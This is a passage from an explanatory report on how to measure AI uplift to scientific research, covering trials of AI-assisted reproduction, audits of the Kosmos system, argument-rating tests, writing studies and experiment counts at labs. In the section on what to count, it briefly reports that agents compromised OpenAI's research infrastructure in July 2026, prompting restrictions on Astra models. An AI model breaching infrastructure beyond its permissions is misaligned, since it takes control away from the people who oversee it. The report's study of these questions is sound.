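The uplift is the difference between the first two conditions, and the trial found no benefit from AI assistance. AI-assisted teams were about as good as teams without AI at reproducing results and proposing checks, and no faster. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that the AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors per team (95% interval 0.30 to 1.74), after adjusting for factors such as team size and skill.

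The trial could hardly have found that AI helped with reproduction, because 94% of the teams without AI succeeded. Rerunning code also involves little interpretation. Finding errors involves more, since a team has to notice that, say, a variable doesn't measure what the paper claims. Teams missed 85% of the known errors on average, so there was plenty of room to improve on that task.

The AI-assisted teams' deficit in major errors found is less certain than the interval suggests. Brodeur and colleagues found that the share of known errors missed was only 4 percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for teams without AI (−5 to 14), a difference that could easily be chance. The number of major errors found also varied widely among the teams without AI, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The teams without AI that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more than every other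 group, so a few teams or papers may account for much of the gap.

False alarms averaged 0.68 per team and did not differ significantly between conditions. The AI-led teams' main problem was missing real errors rather than reporting ones ChatGPT had invented.

Motivation may have affected the results too. Participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they did, so teams with a chatbot may have been tempted to leave the tedious checking to it. The organisers also trusted the AI-led teams not to open the files.

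The events took place between February and November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results for AI-led teams are out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that newer agents can do this work. The benchmark *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can judge if a paper's findings match its data and code. Measuring uplift would still require repeating the trial with current agents, preferably on papers that are harder to reproduce.

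### Checking an AI's statements one by one

When an AI system interprets data by itself, experts can audit its report statement by statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe such an audit of Kosmos, a research system built by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective, and it analyses the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours before writing reports.

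Mitchener and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by type. Expert scientists tried to confirm each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The percentages published for each type imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
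| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was much less accurate at interpreting its findings than at analyzing data. The accuracy for interpretation is based on only 19 statements, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but the gap is probably real.

The overall figure overstates how well Kosmos interpreted results, because more than half of the statements came from data analysis. With equal numbers of each type, the figure would have been about 75%. Even that would treat every statement as equally important, although a wrong interpretation invalidates a reported discovery and a wrong detail may not. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noticed that it often made claims that were too strong.

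In one run, for example, Kosmos received data from a study, unpublished at the time, of how cooling protects mouse brains from injury. It reached the same main conclusion as the human researchers, that cooling mostly affected the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then used the levels of certain chemicals to rule out a rival explanation, but testing that explanation properly would have required measurements over time, which the dataset didn't contain.

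An audit like this doesn't measure uplift, because it covers only what the AI produced alone. Human scientists also misinterpret results, and the audit included none of their statements for comparison.

Mitchener and colleagues also tried to estimate how much work Kosmos saves. Seven academic groups judged that the findings from a full run would have taken them about six months on average. The researchers separately estimated about four months, by allowing 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers Kosmos read and two hours for each of its 166 data analyses. But a scientist working without Kosmos would probably have read far fewer papers and chosen her analyses more carefully, so neither figure shows how much Kosmos speeds up work she would have done anyway.

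Experimenters could turn the audit into an uplift study by randomly giving some scientists access to Kosmos, having everyone write up the same dataset, and asking auditors to check the statements without knowing whether their writers had access. Each scientist should submit a fixed number of main conclusions. Otherwise, scientists could raise their accuracy by adding easy statements about the data.

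### Judging arguments without an answer key

Some disputes about interpretation can't soon be settled by experiment, so researchers have to judge the arguments. The November 2026 evaluations that Kinniment and colleagues presented for METR included a test of this ability. AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

The test probably resembles one that METR (2026) used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) introduced that test, using 951 critiques of positions in ethics, politics, AI safety and other subjects. Nobody can look up whether a moral theory is correct, but Cooper and colleagues argue that people can more easily agree on whether a particular objection to it works. Their raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including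 how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target and how good it was overall.

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. The raters gave almost full marks to a different critique, which is that the moral claim enters through the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so are her beliefs about what people ought to do.

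Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its ranking of critiques of the same position with a human rater's. The error for each pair in the wrong order is the difference between the two human scores, and the error for each pair in the right order is zero. If the human scores are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.0 and the model swaps the last two, its average error over the three pairs is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Among models available in 2025, GPT-5 did best with 0.080, while random scores gave 0.173. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because developers train that kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

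*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also uses a second score, which measures the distance between the model's ratings and the human ones. Unlike ranking errors, this distance shows whether a model is too generous to every critique. The overall rating gets half of the weight in this score.

Cooper made 946 of the 951 reference ratings herself, so a model that disagrees with her loses points even when she is wrong. She discussed large disagreements with other raters and rechecked ratings where the strongest AI judges differed most from hers, which probably removed some mistakes. A model could also do well by recognising from the style who wrote each critique, because critiques by AI were disproportionately weak and long ones by the research team were almost always strong.

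Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has only a few tests of judgement like this, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at such work. The test also measures the AI working alone. To measure uplift, researchers would have one group rate the critiques with an AI's assessment and another group rate them without it, then compare both groups' ratings with the reference ratings.

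### Confidence without accuracy

Claude Opus 4 supported its score for the Aunt Dahlia critique with a clear explanation of every quality it had rated. A reader who hadn't thought the argument through could easily have believed the explanation. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when your own judgement, or a quick check, would have given a better one. Fluent explanations encourage overreliance because they may make people more confident without making them more accurate.

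Suppose researchers interpret a set of results correctly 60% of the time, with or without AI. Without it, they are 65% confident in each conclusion, and their average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.65², or about 0.24. With AI, they are 90% confident, and the score worsens to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. This harm would appear as no effect in a study that recorded only accuracy and as a large benefit in one that recorded only confidence.

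To see where the harm comes from, experimenters can record each person's conclusion before and after she sees the AI's. Suppose a researcher is right about 60 of 100 results and the AI about 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, only the AI is right in 28 cases, and only the researcher is right in 18. If she always adopts the AI's answer, she gets 70 right. If she switches to it in half of each group, she gets 65. If she switches in 21 of the 28 and only 6 of the 18, she gets 75, more than either gets alone. The study should report switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately, because the same final accuracy can come from trusting the AI too much or too little. The main drawback is that people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to change it than in ordinary work.

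Some evidence suggests that researchers misjudge how much AI helps them check results. In focus groups after the reproducibility trial, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times showed no such gain. Only 25 people from all three conditions took part, and they already knew the trial's main results. Brodeur and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people working with AI often did no better than the AI alone, and sometimes did worse because they trusted it too much or too little.

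When teams use AI, the tools may also produce material faster than the team can evaluate it together. This happened when Farach et al. (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, asked teams to produce an empirical paper with the help of Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools. People working in private chat sessions also lost track of what their colleagues had found. The study was a pilot without a control group, and deadline pressure may have contributed to these problems. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of oversight of AI-assisted social science, suggests that human checking helps. However, it had only 20 runs per condition and treats its findings on how people and AI complement each other as exploratory.

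An uplift study could measure checking directly by recording the share of the AI's interpretations that someone on the team compared with the data. The experimenters could also slip in a few interpretations they know to be wrong and count how many reach the final paper.

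## How can help with scientific writing be measured?

Suppose the researcher studying Spanish medical answers drafts her paper with a chatbot. She finishes in two weeks instead of four, writes a second paper in the time she saved, and both papers read smoothly. But the chatbot has dropped her warning that the graders marked Spanish answers more harshly, so readers conclude that the model gives worse medical answers in Spanish.

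A study of her writing could record four outcomes:

- the time she spent
- the number of papers she finished
- the quality of the prose
- the quality of the science conveyed, meaning how well readers understand what she found and how far to trust it

AI improved the first three outcomes and worsened the fourth. Researchers can measure the first two from logs and publication records. They need readers to judge the third and fourth, and readers have trouble telling those two apart.

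### Good prose raises scores for the science

Jan Feld, Corinna Lines and Libby Ross tested how much good prose affects experts' judgement of a paper. Thirty economists each judged five papers by PhD students in their original form and five different papers after language editing. The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations better overall and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference, according to Marginal Revolution's *Writing Matters* (2022). Writing experts, who judged the prose itself, scored the edited papers 0.6 standard deviations higher, according to Conversable Economist's *Better Writing is Perceived as Better Thinking* (2024).

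If AI improved the prose by the same amount in an uplift study, raters might report a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations in overall quality even if the research hadn't changed. The economists spent less than eight minutes on each paper, and reviewers who read more closely may be less influenced by the prose. Some of the gain may also be deserved, because the writing experts judged the key message easier to find in the edited papers, and that helps a paper convey its science.

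AI makes good prose a weaker sign that a paper reports careful work. Suppose half of all papers report careful work, and 80% of the careful papers are well written, compared with 40% of the careless ones. A well-written paper then has a 67% chance of being careful (0.8/1.2). If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 51% (0.95/1.85), barely above the 50% chance for any paper. Raters who still treat good prose as a sign of careful work will overrate AI-assisted papers.

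### Counting papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., *Science*, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. After scientists began using language models, their output rose relative to that of similar scientists who had not, by an estimated 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

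Nobody had recorded who used AI, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the human and AI versions. If the word frequencies in a later abstract were close enough to the AI's, they counted its author as an AI user from that paper onwards. ProMarket's *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output. We Should Embrace It* (2026) describes a simpler method from a separate study. That study flagged authors who used words such as "delve" and "meticulous", whose frequency had at least tripled between 2022 and 2024, and matched them with unflagged authors who had almost identical records in 2021.

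Both methods miss people who edit the AI's text heavily. If these people end up in the comparison group, the estimated effect of AI will be too low. Selection can also make the estimate too high. For example, a scientist facing a promotion decision in 2024 may both start using a chatbot and finish all her half-written papers. Matching her with a scientist who looked the same in 2021 would not correct for this.

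The detection method can create a similar problem. Suppose nobody uses AI and the detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts. An author who posts ten papers has a 40% chance of being labelled an AI user (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while an author who posts one has a 5% chance. Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors' output before and after adoption, which removes lasting differences between people but not the effect of a productive spell that began around the time of the first flagged paper. They acknowledge this problem and don't present their estimates as causal.

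The estimated gain ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. We would expect this pattern if AI mostly saves people the effort of writing in a second language. But paper counts can also rise because authors split their results into smaller papers or post drafts sooner.

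### Complex prose and publication

Kusumegi and colleagues also checked whether prose still signals quality. They measured its complexity with the Flesch reading-ease formula:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. Text with 30 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 7, which counts as more complex. As a proxy for scientific quality, the study used whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024.

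More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. This is plausible, but complexity among AI-assisted papers may also reflect how much of the text the AI wrote. Authors who have a chatbot write most of a paper probably differ from those who use it to fix their grammar.

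Complex prose isn't necessarily good prose, either. I, Science's *AI is writing more in science* reports that the editors of the journal *Organization Science* used the same formula, among others, but treated harder text as worse writing. Submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, while writing quality has fallen by their measures. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* adds that, among 6,957 submissions, manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal. Longer words and sentences therefore count as impressive prose in one analysis and bad prose in the other, so the formula needs to be checked against readers' judgments.

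### A weekend in Mannheim

Random assignment removes the selection problem. *Lessons from an AI-Sprint* (Wendering, Ratkovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment, meaning that the organisers had recorded their plan in advance. In September 2024, the University of Mannheim and the publisher Springer Nature invited 22 early-career social scientists to spend three days improving their own draft papers.

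After participants got an introduction to two AI tools, the organisers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Those with AI could use it for anything from polishing sentences to drafting whole sections. Because everyone had the same three days, the experiment measured quality, not time. Five faculty members rated the manuscripts as they stood before and after the weekend.

In *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing*, Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues (2025) report that AI raised ratings of clarity by 0.49 points (p = 0.009) and coherence by 0.43 points (p = 0.036). They found no effect on ratings of originality, methodological rigour, depth of analysis or use of the literature.

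With so few people, the lack of an effect on those four qualities is weak evidence that AI didn't affect them. If each condition had 11 people, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. Ratings from before the weekend help because they show who started with a better draft. If they had a 0.8 correlation with the later ratings, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.7 standard deviations, which is still large. AI could have made the papers moderately more or less original without the experiment detecting it.

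The gains in clarity and coherence are also uncertain. Testing six qualities gives six chances of a false positive. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and the p-value for clarity is just above that. The correction is probably too harsh, since raters who find a paper clear will tend to find it coherent too. The result is also what most people would have predicted from a chatbot in 2024, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it.

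Wendering and colleagues don't say whether the raters knew which manuscripts came from the AI group. The raters might also have given the science credit for better prose. The scores for rigour show no sign of this, but if a third of the gain in clarity had carried over to them, as in the study of economists, they would have risen by only about 0.16 points, probably too little for this experiment to detect.

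Other outcomes from the weekend are harder to use. Journals have published three of the 22 participants' papers, but everyone got the AI tools afterwards, so publication doesn't measure what AI contributed. The organisers also counted types of words in participants' written reflections, but the two accounts of the weekend contradict each other on whether people with AI used more or fewer words about time.

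Wendering and colleagues suggest that other universities hold similar events with a shared rubric and pool the results. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 800 people, or 36 such weekends. If earlier ratings were as informative as in the example above, 13 weekends might be enough. The AI models would change over the course of these events, so the pooled result would average over several generations of models.

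### Feedback on 31,020 preprints

A much larger trial tested AI feedback on finished drafts. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned preprints posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024 to receive AI feedback or nothing. Authors in the feedback group got an email with a private link to a review of their paper, alternative titles and a grammar check. The trial included 31,020 preprints, excluding those that authors had revised before the emails went out.

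Within a month, authors had posted 0.044 revisions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group. The difference, a relative increase of 12.55%, was statistically significant. It amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers, or roughly 80 across the whole feedback group.

This is an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone assigned to each condition, including authors who never opened the email. Comparing only those who read the feedback with the control group would reintroduce selection bias, because authors who open such emails may be the ones already planning a revision. However, including authors who never read the feedback dilutes the effect. If 20% of the papers had an author who read the feedback, and the email had no effect on the rest, the effect among papers whose feedback was read would be 0.005/0.20 = 0.025, or 25 extra revisions per 1,000.

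That calculation fails if the email itself prompted revisions. An author who gets a message about a paper she posted three months ago may remember a typo and fix it without clicking the link. A placebo email, with no AI feedback, would have shown how often this happens, but the control group got no email. Wang and colleagues argue that authors would have dismissed an empty mass email as spam, but a generic checklist for authors, sent with the same kind of link, might have made a usable placebo. They also point out that recipients used more AI in later papers, and that there were hints of more substantive changes in recipients' revisions. The increase in AI use is weak evidence, since an email promoting AI feedback could encourage people to try AI even if the feedback was useless.

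The effect was concentrated among less established authors. Revisions rose by 18.9% for authors earlier in their careers, by 20.2% for those with a lower h-index (a measure based on how many well-cited papers someone has), and by 19.9% for papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries. For the more established groups, the effects were small and not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that less established authors may have less access to colleagues' criticism. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another by chance, so the difference between groups needs its own test.

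Revisions also don't always improve a paper. Authors may post a new version just to add a funder's name, and they can follow bad advice. Raters could compare the old and new versions, but an average over all the papers would hide almost any benefit. Even if each extra revision improved its paper by one standard deviation, the feedback group's average quality would rise by only 0.005 standard deviations. To measure quality, a trial would have to reach authors while they are still writing, when most will change the draft anyway.

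### Satisfied authors and errors found

Conferences have begun offering feedback at that stage. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) reads a manuscript and lists possible errors and improvements for the authors alone. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, report surveys from pilots at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and ICML, one on machine learning:

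| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Reported theory gaps that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | not reported | 31% |

Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. Almost all of the STOC authors would use PAT again, though barely half found its feedback mostly factual. This is reasonable, because finding one real error in a proof can justify an hour spent reading reports of errors that aren't there.

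The satisfaction figures also vary between accounts. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that 73.3% of 869 ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, not 90.7%. For STOC, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that 97% found it helpful, but that figure covers only people who agreed to have their feedback published. PAT reviewed about 4,500 papers at ICML, so most authors who used it probably didn't answer the survey.

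The conferences NeurIPS and ICLR followed in May and September 2026. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues report in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 54.4% of NeurIPS respondents noticed "an improvement in performance", which could refer to the tool or to the respondents' papers.

The answers about theory gaps and new experiments are more useful because they concern things authors did. But they don't show what authors would have done without AI. Authors reread their papers in the week before a deadline, and some would have found the same gaps themselves.

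Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues measured how many errors PAT finds by testing it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors, most of them serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. PAT found 89.7% of the errors, and a single request to its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55.2%. The pilots at STOC and ICML used an older model, so these figures don't show how many errors PAT caught there. The published results also don't include a count of false alarms, which is needed because a tool that objected to every line would find all 29 errors. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, warned authors that PAT may flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

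*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 past computer architecture submissions from Wu's own group. Ten AI reviewers commented on each submission. On average, they raised 85% of the human reviewers' concerns about a paper. They raised 139 of the 145 concerns that Wu's system classed as major. They also made 29 comments per paper that matched no human concern.

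Those extra comments probably include both false alarms and problems that the human reviewers missed, since reviewers often disagree with each other. The 85% may be too high, because an AI model judged the matches and counted partial ones. With about 94 comments per paper, some will also match by luck, because a comment like "add more baselines" fits almost any paper. Comparing the AI's comments with human reviews of a different paper would show how many matches come from such generic comments.

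Despite the paper's title, Wu didn't test whether the feedback improved any drafts. A conference could test this by using a lottery to give half of the interested authors AI feedback before the deadline and the other half afterwards. Experts who don't know which authors got early feedback would then search a sample of the submitted papers for specific errors. An overall score wouldn't be enough because, as Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues warn, removing the obvious problems can make a paper look stronger than it is.

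### Asking readers what they learned

The most direct way to measure how much science a paper conveys is to ask readers what it found. Experimenters could give every writer the same results, with a known weakness such as the harsh marking of Spanish answers, and let a random half of the writers use AI to write them up. Beforehand, an independent expert would write down the strongest claim the results support and its main limits. Each reader would read one paper for ten minutes, put it away, and then state the claim, say when it might not hold, and estimate how likely it is to be true.

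An invented set of results shows what this could add:

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the prose (1–5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Readers who stated the claim correctly | 60% | 80% |
| Readers who named its main limit | 50% | 35% |

The readers' answers show that AI made the claim easier to understand but also made readers more likely to miss its main limitation. A study that recorded only the ratings would not detect this problem and would report a clear success.

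Real papers have no such answer key, but authors can write their claim in one sentence before they start drafting. Graders can then check whether readers come away with the same claim. When NeurIPS (2026) required position papers to be substantially human-written, it warned that AI text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant. This check would catch that problem. It wouldn't catch an author who overclaims from the start, so an expert still has to judge how far the claim holds.

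The readers should be people who would normally read such a paper, and they don't have to be specialists who are hard to find. But a study needs many writers as well as many readers.

Experimenters can also test whether AI writing makes bad research harder to recognise. They would give some writers a sound study to write up and others the same study with a serious flaw, then ask readers to rate how much they trust the findings. Suppose that, without AI, the sound papers score 4.0 and the flawed ones 3.0. With AI, they score 4.2 and 3.8. The average rises by half a point, but the gap between sound and flawed papers shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, so readers are worse at telling which findings to trust.

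## What does the number of experiments per researcher show?

Counting experiments costs almost nothing, whereas testing readers and collecting expert ratings take time and money. Most experiments in AI research run as jobs on shared computers, and the logs record who started each job, when, and how much computing power (or "compute") it used. Dividing a month's experiments by the number of researchers gives a measure that is based on real projects and needs no raters, whose tastes or suspicion of AI could distort it. An organisation can also calculate it for past months if it kept the logs.

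OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the number of experiments per "active experimenter" was higher in August than at any time since it began tracking the measure in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly.

### What to count

The number of experiments per researcher depends on what counts as one experiment. A researcher looking for the best setting for a training program might try 50 values, which could count as one experiment or as 50. Counting the questions researchers are trying to answer makes more sense than counting the jobs they run, but the logs record only jobs, so researchers would have to label each job with the question behind it.

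A count of experiments should include jobs that run properly, even if they show that the researcher's idea doesn't work, but not jobs that crash, because she learns nothing about her question from them. Jobs that AI agents start by themselves are harder to classify. Excluding them leaves out part of what AI contributes, but if they count, an agent can double the total overnight by trying random settings. It is probably best to report the total both with and without them.

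Some jobs have purposes other than improving a model. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and restricted its training systems. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement-learning experiments on its Astra models went to testing new safety and security measures. Those runs were necessary, but their number is a poor measure of how fast the research itself was moving.

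The result can reverse if the average includes only researchers who run experiments. In a hypothetical laboratory, ten researchers run 20 experiments each and ten others run none. With AI, the first ten run 30 each and the others run five each. Experiments per researcher rise from 10 to 17.5, but experiments per active experimenter fall from 20 to 17.5, even though everyone runs more experiments.

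Compute matters because the count is a ratio:

experiments per researcher = compute per researcher / compute per experiment

If compute per researcher doubles and the number of experiments per researcher triples, the average experiment uses a third less compute. The clearest comparison would give teams with and without AI the same amount of compute. If that isn't possible, a laboratory can publish the typical size of an experiment alongside the number of experiments.

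### Has any laboratory published a before and after?

No laboratory in any field appears to have published the number of experiments it ran per researcher before and after adopting AI. OpenAI's series comes closest, but it starts more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it has no period without AI and can only show how the number changed as coding agents spread.

The August record also coincided with a shift of compute away from Astra. On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra. The following week, the compute used for Astra experiments fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and experiments on other models used about 85% of the compute this freed. If those models needed less compute per experiment, the switch alone would have raised the number of experiments.

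Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements for the public to follow: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies allocate compute. It does not include the number of experiments per researcher among these measurements.

In other sciences, the count might hardly change even if AI helps. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory. A chatbot can plan an experiment in seconds, but the cells still take as long to grow. With AI's help, a biologist might choose experiments much better but still run ten a month, so the count would stay the same.

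### More experiments, fewer useful ones

OpenAI's most quoted figure is that its research organisation uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures running time, including time spent on failed attempts and abandoned approaches. It raises the question of how much of the activity changes the next research decision.

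AI can increase the number of experiments a researcher runs by more than it increases the number of useful ones. Suppose a researcher ran 10 experiments a month without AI, and 40% of them changed a decision, such as whether to keep working on an idea. With AI she runs 30, and 20% change a decision. She runs three times as many experiments, but the number that change a decision has risen only from 4 to 6. She also has 30 results to read, so she may have less time to think about each one.

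The logs don't show which results changed a decision. Before each run, researchers could write down what they would do after each possible result, then record what they actually did. This takes a few minutes per experiment and relies on their honesty, which makes the measure less appealing.

Changing a decision is also a crude standard. A result can make a researcher much surer of her plan without changing it, which is worth something. A finer measure is informativeness, the amount by which she should expect an experiment to change her beliefs:

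informativeness = sum over all possible results of (chance of the result × change in belief it would cause)

In the earlier example of the Spanish medical answers, the researcher could add questions that doctors wrote in Spanish. Finding a gap would raise her belief in weak medical knowledge from 50% to 82%, and finding none would lower it to 11%. She has a 55% chance of finding a gap, so the informativeness of this design is 0.55 × 32 + 0.45 × 39, or about 35 percentage points. The informativeness of her original design, which used only translated questions, is zero.

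A researcher learns much less from repeating an experiment than from running it the first time. If she runs the better design twice with fresh questions, the two results together should move her belief by 38.5 points on average, only 3.5 more than one result would. An agent could easily run the repeat for her, which would double her number of experiments.

These figures depend on the researcher's own estimates of how likely each result is, which can be badly wrong. But even rough estimates would show which experiments could change her mind.

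### The same compute, cut into smaller pieces

When AI supplies more ideas but the compute stays fixed, researchers can test them all only by making each experiment smaller. Take a researcher with enough compute for 10 experiments a month, each with an 80% chance of detecting a worthwhile improvement. AI gives her 20 more ideas of the same quality, so she runs 30 experiments with a third of the data each. The margin of error becomes about 1.7 times (√3) as wide, and the chance of detecting the improvement falls to about 37%. If one idea in five really works, she can expect these results:

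| | 10 large experiments | 30 small experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that work | 2 | 6 |
| Working ideas she detects | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Useless ideas that look good by chance | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Smaller experiments are a reasonable choice here because they let her find about 38% more working ideas. But that is far less than three times as many, and the share of her apparent successes that are false rises from 11% to 21%. Another risk in AI research is that an idea that works on a small model fails on a large one.

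### From eight times the code to twice the research

Experiments are also only one part of research. OpenAI expects that as AI takes over some tasks, those that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. To estimate uplift from the number of experiments, we therefore need a model of how experiments combine with the rest of research.

Thomas Kwa of METR worked through such a model in a July 2026 note, using lines of code instead of experiments. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa asked what the eightfold increase implies about uplift in Redwood Research's literal sense, a speed-up of everything a researcher does.

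His simplest model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, multiplies the two kinds of work together:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that this share was half and that AI doesn't help with the other work. Eight times the code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

This model makes a particular assumption about how well code can substitute for other work. The general version has a parameter σ for this. At σ = 0 the two are like left and right shoes, so extra code is useless without extra thinking. At high values they are nearly interchangeable. Kwa calculated what an eightfold increase would imply in each case, assuming that researchers divide their time to get the most research done:

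| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If thinking were a severe bottleneck, researchers would spend less time coding and more time thinking. They could then produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, and that speed-up would free a lot of time for thinking. If code could replace thinking, they would code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up would explain the eightfold increase. The estimated uplift is similar in both cases.

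That stability is partly luck, because it is strongest when code output rises about 7.4-fold. For a 4.4-fold increase, the same equations give 2.23x at σ = 0.5 and 1.97x at σ = 2.

The factor of 4.4 is a realistic alternative. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is 8/1.83, or about 4.4. Kwa also tried assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which gave an uplift of 2.33x to 2.66x without the correction for wordiness and 1.84x to 2.08x with it. He concluded that the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x.

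Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, accepted that 2x was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5x, and the simplest model then gives only about 1.6x. Kwa replies to part of this in the note. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the spring, when AI was already writing most of the code, so growing wordiness probably explains little of that rise. Low-value code could explain more of it. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the new code is worth having, which only Anthropic could investigate.

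Kwa's figure doesn't show whether AI helps with ideas or interpretation, because he assumed that it doesn't. If AI made all the work other than coding 1.3 times faster, the uplift in the simplest model would be 3.22x instead of 2.83x. But researchers would still spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, so the number of experiments per researcher would be the same.

We can apply the same model to the researcher whose experiments tripled. If running experiments used to take 40% of her time and nothing else changed, her uplift would be 3^0.4, or about 1.55x. If we count only the experiments that changed a decision, which rose by half, her uplift would be 1.5^0.4, or about 1.18x.

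### The output of a whole laboratory

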